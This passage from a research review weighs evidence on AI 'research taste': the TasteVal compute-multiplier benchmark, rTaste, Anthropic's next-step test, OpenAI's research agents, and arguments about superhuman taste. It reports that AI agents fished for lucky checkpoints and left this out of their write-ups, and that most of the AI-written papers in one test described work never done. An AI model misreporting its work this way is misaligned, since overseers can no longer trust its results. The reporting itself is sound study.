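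This doesn't show that people have five times the taste of AI systems, for two reasons. First, people writing in 2026 had seen that year's new models and papers, which the agents' library left out, and this gave the human papers more in common with each other. Second, weaker models sometimes did better than stronger ones, which probably shouldn't happen with a good measure of taste. In one setting for machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched 5.95% of the weighted parts of human papers, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and more capable model, matched 2.30%. This may be because vaguer proposals match more papers.

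Judging a model's research ideas by citation counts or agreement with a field can reward conformity. A model gets no credit for proposing an excellent direction that nobody else pursues. The outsiders who moved into a field after a star scientist's death would have scored badly if their ideas had been compared with what the field was doing before.

Zhong and colleagues addressed this objection by having experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most of them were weak rather than ahead of their time. But the experts were judging unexecuted ideas, and may have undervalued unusual ones for the same reasons as the rest of the field. Progress also depends most on the few best unusual ideas, and a low average rating is weak evidence of how good those are.

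### Comparing Claude's next step with a researcher's

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on real work at the company. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether that suggestion was better than what the researcher had actually done next.

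Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

These figures come only from cases where the researcher's choice was already known to be poor, so an ordinary suggestion could often beat it. They don't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. In a check on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

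That second set is skewed the other way, since a choice picked for being good is hard to improve on. Together, the two results give a rough idea of the overall balance. If every decision were of one kind or the other, and Claude won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, researchers would have to go off course in about 68% of their decisions for Claude to win half the time overall. Researchers at a leading AI company probably don't go off course that often.

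The judge was also Claude, which may prefer suggestions that resemble what it would have written. It compared a step whose consequences it could see with an untested suggestion, which may look better than it is because its complications never appeared. The low score on the second set shows that the judge didn't favour Claude every time, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. It probably reflects some real improvement in tactical taste, unless newer models have just become better at writing suggestions that Claude prefers. Anthropic calls it an early signal and thinks research taste could be just another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. It also says large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals, and that the judgment separating a great researcher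 from a competent one might not come from more compute and data.

### Choosing among their own experiments

In Anthropic's comparison, nobody carried out Claude's suggestions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had AI agents propose experiments and then tried to run all of them, including the ones the agents ranked lowest. Six models each read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and estimated the chance of passing it. It also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Separate AI systems then wrote the code and ran nearly all of the 415 experiments.

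rTaste therefore combines two standards. Whether a result passed its threshold is a fact about the experiment, but three AI models decided how valuable each experiment was after seeing the results. Two of those three were also among the models that proposed experiments, and the study has no human baseline.

The agents could forecast their results to some extent. Kanke measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the general pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well, so the agents' search of the literature and the code had not measurably improved their forecasts.

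Passing a threshold is a poor measure of an experiment's worth, because the agents set their own thresholds. Four of the proposed experiments tested nearly the same hypothesis, and the evidence supported it each time. Three passed because their agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its agent had required 8.

The rankings are a more direct test of taste. The experiment an agent ranked first was also the one the AI judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

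The agents usually wrote the most obvious experiments first and tended to rank them highest. The AI judges favoured obvious experiments too, so the 38% may partly reflect a shared preference for safe ideas. Agreement among human researchers has the same problem, but here the agents and judges are all language models, and some models served as both.

Better taste might still show in the agents' proposals. The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers wouldn't think of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way. Only about 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction.

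The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so a bad ranking had no consequences for them. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same limited budget and letting them decide how to spend it. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal comes closer to this, because poor choices there leave a model with less compute.

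## Do AI systems choosing experiments get more from a compute budget than human experts?

In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn released TasteVal, which gives AI models and human experts the same research problems, the same computing time and the same assistant to write the code. The best model got about twice as much from its compute as the best of the few experts who tried each problem. AI systems did much worse in other 2026 tests that left more of the research to them.

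### Separating judgment from coding

TasteVal divides the work between two roles. The *Researcher*, which is either the model under test or a human expert, describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but may not write or run experiment code. The *Coder*, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the numbers. It isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

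This split isolates taste only if the Coder adds no judgment of its own, so two other AI systems check the exchange. One rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other sends back reports that interpret the results or suggest a next step.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. The tasks include selecting training data, training language models from scratch and making a model resist malicious prompts. The instructions for a similar, unused task are public. In that task, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The lower the model's prediction error on clean text, averaged over the nine languages, the better the choice.

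The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. If every language got an equal share of the training text, the model would see each Zulu page four or five times. Many of these pages are menus, spam or poor translations. The Researcher has to decide which pages to throw out, how often to repeat the good ones, and how much computing time to use to test these choices.

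Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and can last up to 120 hours in total. Experiments run one at a time, and thinking between them uses no computing time. The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a hidden set.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became its baseline. The 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts at each task.

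### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 1 at the end of her 40 hours, while the model reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Its progress beyond 1 doesn't count, because the expert never reached those scores.

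If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

This method can't tell very weak models apart, and it gives a model no credit for finishing far above the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in release date, and then convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline. For the newest models, the published multiplier is a comparison with Opus 5.0 multiplied by a conversion rate. The conversion rates between references varied up to ninefold from task to task.

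A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. This doesn't necessarily mean a laboratory could manage with half as many chips, because extra time lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

To test whether the split between Researcher and Coder lowers models' results, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the Coder, so directing the Coder did no measurable harm. But the Coder was also Opus 4.8, and the ratio between the two results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67.

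### Fast growth in efficiency, slow growth in scores

The table gives the results for some of the models. It also gives the quality of their final results, on a scale where a trivial solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
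| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Taken literally, a multiplier of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 needs about 17 hours to do what took the best expert 40. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

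Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2 and held up in most of Jaffe and Sherburn's robustness checks, which included dropping the newest models and changing the references. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

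From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by 63%. The multiplier can rise much faster than the score because the first improvements to a solution come quickly and later ones take much longer. Suppose the expert reaches half of her final score after 2 hours, 70% after 6, and all of it after 40. A model that reaches 50% of her final score then has a multiplier of 0.05, one that reaches 70% has a multiplier of 0.15, and one that reaches 100% has a multiplier of 1. The score rises by about 40% at each step, but the multiplier first triples and then rises almost sevenfold.

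So a steady improvement in scores can produce an accelerating compute multiplier once models reach the flat part of the curve. This may explain part of the change in December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, ending it where the curve is steeper, the compute multiplier took longer to double and final scores doubled in as little as 10.5 months, which brought the two growth rates closer together.

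The acceleration is still real in the sense that a company would need less compute to get a given improvement. But the three-month doubling time depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find on these eight tasks, so it would apply to a company's own research only if improvements there get harder to find in a similar way.

### How good was the human baseline?

The comparison favors the experts in some ways. Their baseline is the best attempt at each task, while a model's result is the average of its six attempts. An expert's run also cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Only about $100 of each was for computing time. For the price of one expert run, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result, but this would use 32 times the compute.

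In other ways the experts were at a disadvantage. They could not ask an AI for advice, as researchers at AI companies can. They also had to get used to describing experiments for the Coder. The checking system rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description was too vague. Rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice, so they probably did little to hurt their results.

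A more serious weakness is that, with 24 experts on eight tasks, there were only three per task. The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5 accounts for variation between tasks and between the models' runs, but it treats the experts' results as fixed. One stronger expert on each of a few tasks could have changed the baseline noticeably. Opus 5.5's lead over experts of this kind is therefore less certain than an interval entirely above 1 suggests.

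TasteVal has the right design for measuring how much human researchers differ, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that the experts' performance varied widely. But three people per task are too few to estimate how taste is distributed.

The AI Futures Model's scale for taste allows a rough conversion. The best of three randomly chosen people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the median, which on that scale means 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. At 2.30 times that level, Opus 5.5 would have 3.3 times the median researcher's taste, or about as much as the best researcher in 400. Across the interval around the 2.30 estimate, it could rank anywhere from the best in 8 to well beyond the best in 1,000. The conversion assumes that the recruits were typical of researchers at AI companies, and it applies only to designing and interpreting experiments on a given problem.

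### What the models did with their 40 hours

Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model, Fable 5.0, sort 540 final submissions by 18 models into four classes of originality. A *tuned* submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings, a *composed* one combines published parts in a new way, a *modified* one changes the structure of a part, and an *invented* one includes a part that is new to the literature. Fable found no invented submissions, and a search of about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs also found none.

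The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of inventions therefore probably reflects what works in 40 hours on one chip, and isn't evidence of a gap between people and AI. But it means TasteVal can't show whether models would find a new method when a problem needs one.

The models' better runs relied less on simple tuning. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs above that were composed. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost no modified submissions.

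*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar result from a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't add new ideas to the best existing solution. They went back to the previous record-holding solution and got most of their speedup by shortening its training schedule. Fable did find changes to the best existing solution.

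More thinking also helped. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep generating tokens while an experiment ran, until it had produced at least 200,000 or the experiment had ended. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. It cost 53% more than the ordinary version at maximum reasoning and was 1.38 times as efficient on the six tasks in this comparison, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

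The gain from lowest to maximum reasoning is large enough to matter for the dispute about compute bottlenecks. With more reasoning, the model needs fewer GPU hours to reach the same score, so AI labour is partly replacing experiment compute. But this result comes from one model on small tasks. It doesn't show how much compute AI labour could replace in a whole laboratory, where that labour might be thousands of times more abundant.

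Models have improved more slowly at predicting scores. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, and measured the errors relative to the usual change in score between experiments in the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half the gap between these figures. At the present pace, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

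Recent gains in the compute multiplier probably come more from proposing better experiments, or making better use of the results, than from better prediction. Better prediction should raise the multiplier by making some experiments unnecessary, but it has improved steadily, by about 0.05 a year, while the multiplier has accelerated suddenly.

In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read closely, the models were worse than the experts at recognising chance results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. It seldom dropped an idea while the experiment was still running.

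On TasteVal, a model's final result comes from hidden data, so a lucky score helps it little. In a real laboratory, someone who mistakes noise for progress may build on the result for months.

### When the score is missing or the question is open

TasteVal's tasks are small, and scoring takes less than ten minutes, with little noise and a clear definition of success. At the leading companies, researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, and they need to know whether a change that helps a small model will also help a very large one. In the published example task, the model has about 33.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the score applies to that same model, so a Researcher never has to judge whether a result would carry over to a larger scale.

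Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the clear score by withholding it on four tasks. The models got a description of the goal but couldn't check how well they were doing. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks without the score, and they would presumably have done worse too.

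Both models responded by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real scores poorly. Choosing how to measure success is an important part of research taste that TasteVal's standard version leaves out.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects more generally to judging progress by narrow tasks with easily checked answers. It presents a July 2026 study in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. The people who had written the papers then graded the agent's work. They were harder to impress than an ordinary reviewer because they had spent months on the same questions.

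Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the journal Nature, describes an agent that ran on Opus 4.8 with six days and a $3,000 budget per paper. For one paper, it had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and for the other, a fault detector for a type of neural network. According to the article, the agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a decent literature review and caught its own fabrications. The original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

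The agent's main failures were in research taste. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't backtrack when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they hardly meant anything. It also left much of its time and compute unused.

Opus 4.8 is the model that came close to the experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. The difference may come from TasteVal's setup. The Researcher is given a problem and a measure of success, sees from each score whether an idea is working, and must continue until the 40 hours are used up. These conditions leave an agent that tends to give up early or miss dead ends with fewer chances to go wrong.

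Two papers are a small sample, though, and authors may prefer their own approach to someone else's. Six days is also a short time for a question that took people months. Some experts quoted in the Nature report thought tighter control of the agent would have fixed part of the problem.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used a task that had a clear score but required a new idea. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times the TasteVal budget, to develop a new way of improving a trained model. They compared the results with a recent method, developed by humans, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen this method in training, and neither had internet access.

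On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. The technique also seemed to copy methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all. Jaffe and Sherburn found no rule-breaking in the leading models' final submissions on TasteVal, but they had designed the prompts and tasks to discourage it.

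The comparison favors the humans because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't produce anything as good. But the models struggled even when they didn't have to come up with the idea. Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several bad results.

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite. Their AI agent at Google tried 107 problems from recent papers and beat the published human result on 86 of them, with an average improvement of 25% across all 107. They reran the released code to confirm the numbers. However, the agent had a human score to beat on each problem, and it helps to know what an earlier attempt achieved. The compute budgets also weren't matched, so the result doesn't show whether the agent chose better experiments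 than people or just ran more of them.

The answer may depend on how thoroughly people have already worked on a problem. METR (2026) compared what AI agents and human researchers achieve for the same money on NanoGPT, a small language model that people have long competed to train faster. It made a preliminary estimate that agents are competitive with people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000. Jaffe and Sherburn compared spending on four TasteVal tasks and found that Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money. They found no budget at which the experts overtook it.

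Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch, so the easy improvements were still there to find. The training methods of a leading AI company are more like NanoGPT, because many capable people have already found the easy improvements. TasteVal could therefore overstate how much Opus 5.5 would help such a company.

Models have changed so quickly that older results may not apply to current ones. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 improved on the starting methods in only 1 of 15 attempts at problems from published papers. GPT-5 also did poorly on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.12, so its failure is weak evidence about models with multipliers above 1.

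Newer models still have trouble reporting what they found. Inc. Russia describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, among them Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition set by the specialists who wrote the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because they described work that the system hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also had the most that passed this check, so the ranking of systems is less reliable than the overall failure rate. Human scientists who checked its verdicts on scientific quality agreed with about two thirds of them.

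### Who chooses the research at OpenAI?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said, Fortune (2026) reported, that "people still set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue", so people still supply most of the strategic taste.

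OpenAI's follow-up to *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

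The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If a team with agents and 70% of its compute would do about as well as a team with all its compute and no agents, the agents make each unit of compute about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as productive. That figure includes the agents' help with coding, so their contribution through better choice of experiments must be smaller. People still direct these agents, so the survey doesn't measure what would happen if the agents chose the experiments themselves.

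OpenAI's staff mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of the main ideas. Some researchers in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Researchers still thought they were better than agents at picking promising directions, though one was not at all sure this would last long.

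Researchers have an interest in believing that their judgment is hard to replace, while OpenAI has a commercial interest in its agents seeming impressive. Despite these opposing interests, they agree that people still choose the research directions, which is fairly good evidence about autumn 2026. This doesn't show that people choose better, because a company would probably be slow to hand over such decisions even to a system with good judgment.

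### Responses to TasteVal

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI that can improve itself without people is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the year he previously expected. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that his reasons included TasteVal and recent results in mathematics that seemed creative to him. TasteVal supports what he says about designing experiments, but gives much less support to what he says about creativity, since no model invented anything on it.

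The test also matters to forecasters because its trend implies much faster improvement in taste than the AI Futures Model had assumed. Three of that model's creators, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, helped Jaffe and Sherburn design the test. This ensured that it measures an input to the model, but a replication by people with no connection to the forecast would be valuable, though difficult because the tasks are secret.

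*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes TasteVal too broadly as evidence about AI's ability to direct its own research. TasteVal's questions are fixed, so it can't measure how well AI systems choose questions in AI research. The paper's own test in political science suggests that this skill can lag behind study design. When Hall and Myers compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

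## How far above the best human could research taste go?

AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher has about ten times the research taste of the best human. If all the later gains also came from taste, the scenario's artificial superintelligence would need about 80 times as much. No test has shown an AI near either level, and the best multiplier on TasteVal was 2.3. Forecasts of larger gains therefore have to rest on arguments about how far taste can exceed the human range.

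### Kokotajlo's argument for headroom

Daniel Kokotajlo made the argument in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment that Ryan Greenblatt replied to. The part about how far research taste could exceed the best human's has five steps.

1. Researchers differ greatly in taste. Kokotajlo guesses that the very best have perhaps ten times as much as someone at the 90th percentile, depending on the field.
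2. The causes of this gap are small. The two researchers have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience.
3. The distribution of taste has a heavy tail and shows no sign of running into a limit.
4. A human population trillions of times larger would therefore include people whose brains differ little from those of today's best scientists, but who have at least ten times their taste.
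5. Possible minds vary far more than human brains do. Among all the minds within a factor of 1,000 of a human brain in size, experience and so on, some should have much better taste still. Kokotajlo would be surprised if they were only ten times better.

The first three steps are claims about people, so evidence can bear on them. The last two are extrapolation.

The evidence for the first step is decent, though it points to a smaller gap. In the AI Futures Model, the best researcher in a thousand has only about 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th percentile. The second step is weaker than it looks, because the same amount of experience can differ greatly in quality. If one researcher has better taste because she spent ten years beside an excellent mentor in a laboratory that tested a new idea every week, then the difference in taste had a large cause. The third step relies on impressions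 of a handful of top researchers, and it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution's tail from so few people.

### What a thousand Earths would add

Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar argument for AI 2027 but used a smaller population. They speculated that the best researcher from 1,000 Earths, or a million, would need perhaps a tenth of the experiment resources that today's best researcher needs for the same progress.

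Whether this is plausible depends on the upper tail of the distribution of research taste. Suppose today's best researcher is the best of a million. The table shows how much better the best researcher in a larger population would be, first under the AI Futures Model's lognormal distribution and then under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.

| Population | Lognormal | Pareto, exponent 3 |
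|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times larger | 1.7 times | 10 times |
| A million times larger | 2.6 times | 100 times |
| A trillion times larger | 5.4 times | 10,000 times |

A tenfold gain from 1,000 Earths therefore requires something like the Pareto curve. But elsewhere in the same forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that research ability is lognormally distributed, which would make the gain from 1,000 Earths much smaller.

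Kokotajlo's comment is more consistent. If the best researcher in a million has ten times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile, a lognormal curve implies that the best researcher in a population a trillion times larger would have about 14 times the taste of the best in a million, which matches his fourth step. For 1,000 Earths, the same curve gives a factor of only 2.3.

### The Lindy analogy and the factor of 1,000

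Kokotajlo and Lifland also used an analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, will probably stand for millennia more. By what they call a "hand-wavy version" of this rule, the limit for humans could be about as far above today's geniuses as the geniuses are above their more ordinary peers.

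Their figure of 10 fits this reading. According to their survey, the best researcher at a leading AI company has about 3 times the taste of the median researcher there, and they guess that the median researcher there has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 10, and by the analogy, they add another gap of the same size above the best researcher.

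Lindy's law holds exactly when lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 2, for example, something that has lasted *x* years will last another *x* years on average. Under an exponential distribution, its age doesn't help predict how long it has left. So using the analogy means already assuming the kind of tail that would give a lot of headroom. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it highly speculative and are confident only that the upper end of the distribution probably isn't at exactly the last point anyone has measured. That claim seems right, but it would also be true if the ceiling were 20% above the best human.

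Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI systems at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best human at selecting experiments, not counting any gain from implementation. They argue that returns don't diminish sharply at the top of the human range and that nothing suggests people are near the limits of general intelligence, but neither reason yields a specific number. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1,000 is nearly six times the surveyed gap between the median and the best researcher.

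Kokotajlo and Lifland think most of the room for improvement in research taste lies outside the human range, because AI systems could try different brain sizes, architectures and learning algorithms. They compare themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. The AI 2027 scenario depicts a progress multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say events would go basically the same way if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

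### A wide human range with a low ceiling

A few researchers could produce far more than the rest without being far more able, because luck and other advantages also affect output. Even after discounting for these, it is plausible that researchers' taste differs by a factor of 2 or 3. But even if the gap between researchers is large, the upper limit on taste might not be far above the best human.

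Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher picks a worthwhile question, designs an experiment that can answer it, and interprets the result correctly. If a median researcher gets each of these right half the time, one project in eight succeeds. If the best researcher gets each right 80% of the time, about half of her projects succeed. She is then about four times as productive as the median researcher, which is close to the forecasters' figure. A researcher who never made a mistake would be only about twice as productive as she is.

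In this example people differ widely, small differences at each step add up to large ones, and hardly anyone is near the limit, so all three of Kokotajlo's claims about people would look true. But the example doesn't account for some questions being worth far more than others. A success rate can't exceed 100%, but the value of a question has no obvious maximum. So the case for a factor of 10 or more depends mainly on finding much better ideas, and less on avoiding mistakes.

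### Standard deviations beyond the last human

Within the human range, each point on the AI Futures Model's scale of standard deviations corresponds to a rank among researchers. No researcher ranks high enough to be at nine standard deviations, so the meaning of that point depends on the formula, and many formulas fit the human range equally well.

The table compares the model's exponential formula with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 times the median researcher's taste.

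| Standard deviations above the median | Exponential | S-shaped, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 (90th percentile) | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3.1 (best in 1,000) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 | 7.6 |
| 9.3 | 51 | 9.4 |

No survey could distinguish a 90th-percentile taste of 1.7 from one of 1.8. A perfect exponential would give a ratio of 1, and the S-shaped curve would give about 0.95. In Lifland's survey of 12 people, the ratio was 1.01 or 0.95. The survey therefore fits a ceiling less than three times above the best human as well as it fits no ceiling.

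*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* caps research taste and describes the model's final stage as "asymptoting at the limits of intelligence". But the modelers have to choose the cap, and human data don't help much with that. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier is a better unit for superhuman taste because it counts GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour measures the same amount of compute whether or not any person could match the result.

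### Results that nobody can foresee

If some experimental results are impossible to predict without running the experiment, even an ideal researcher will sometimes choose badly. If half of the variance in experiments' log values comes from details nobody can know beforehand, the correlation between forecast and true log values can't exceed the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

In the lognormal pool of 100 candidates described earlier, this ideal forecaster gets 4.8 times the value of an average experiment, while a researcher with a correlation of 0.5 gets 3.2 times. Using everything knowable perfectly therefore improves on that researcher by a factor of only 1.5. If everything were predictable, the factor would be 2.6.

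An AI could also consider more candidates, but even a perfect forecaster would have to compare about 10<sup>17</sup> to get 1,000 times as much value as the researcher from the same pool. If the values followed a Pareto curve with an exponent of 2, about 13 million candidates would be enough to reach the same multiple of an average experiment's value. A factor of 1,000 therefore seems out of reach through better ranking alone, unless a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest and an AI can recognise them.

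Kokotajlo replies that what looks unpredictable depends on how well you understand past results. With enough taste, he writes, "you don't need to do experiments at all", because you can infer what you need from those that others have already done.

Biology has a partial precedent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that researchers have used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to predict more than 200 million structures, work that in some ways would have taken millions of researcher-years in the lab. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, and the physics of proteins doesn't change. Someone designing a new kind of AI model has fewer past results that apply.

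The lowest possible forecast error also varies by task. On TasteVal, random variation accounts for about a third of the error in a naive forecast of scores, so better foresight could remove at most two thirds of it. Jaffe and Sherburn required each task's best achievable score to be far beyond expert performance. For most tasks, that score is a theoretical limit of the data, such as the prediction error that even a perfect model would have. Scores far above the experts' are therefore possible in principle, but nobody knows how much of that gap any researcher could close in 40 hours on one chip.

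### Narayanan and Kapoor on tasks unlike chess

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. They think people's main limitation is speed, which matters in chess but not in most areas. In those other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the phenomenon itself, and they think people are already close to that limit.

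Their two test cases were forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either, particularly teams with simple automated tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that these predictions are already wrong or soon will be, and uses the history of chess as a parallel to show how wrong such arguments can turn out to be.

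Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). Choosing AI experiments involves all three. Comparing thousands of candidate designs runs into computational limits. Picking a result that other people will find important is partly like writing. Finding out whether a method works at a larger scale is like waiting for a clinical trial, because the knowledge doesn't exist yet.

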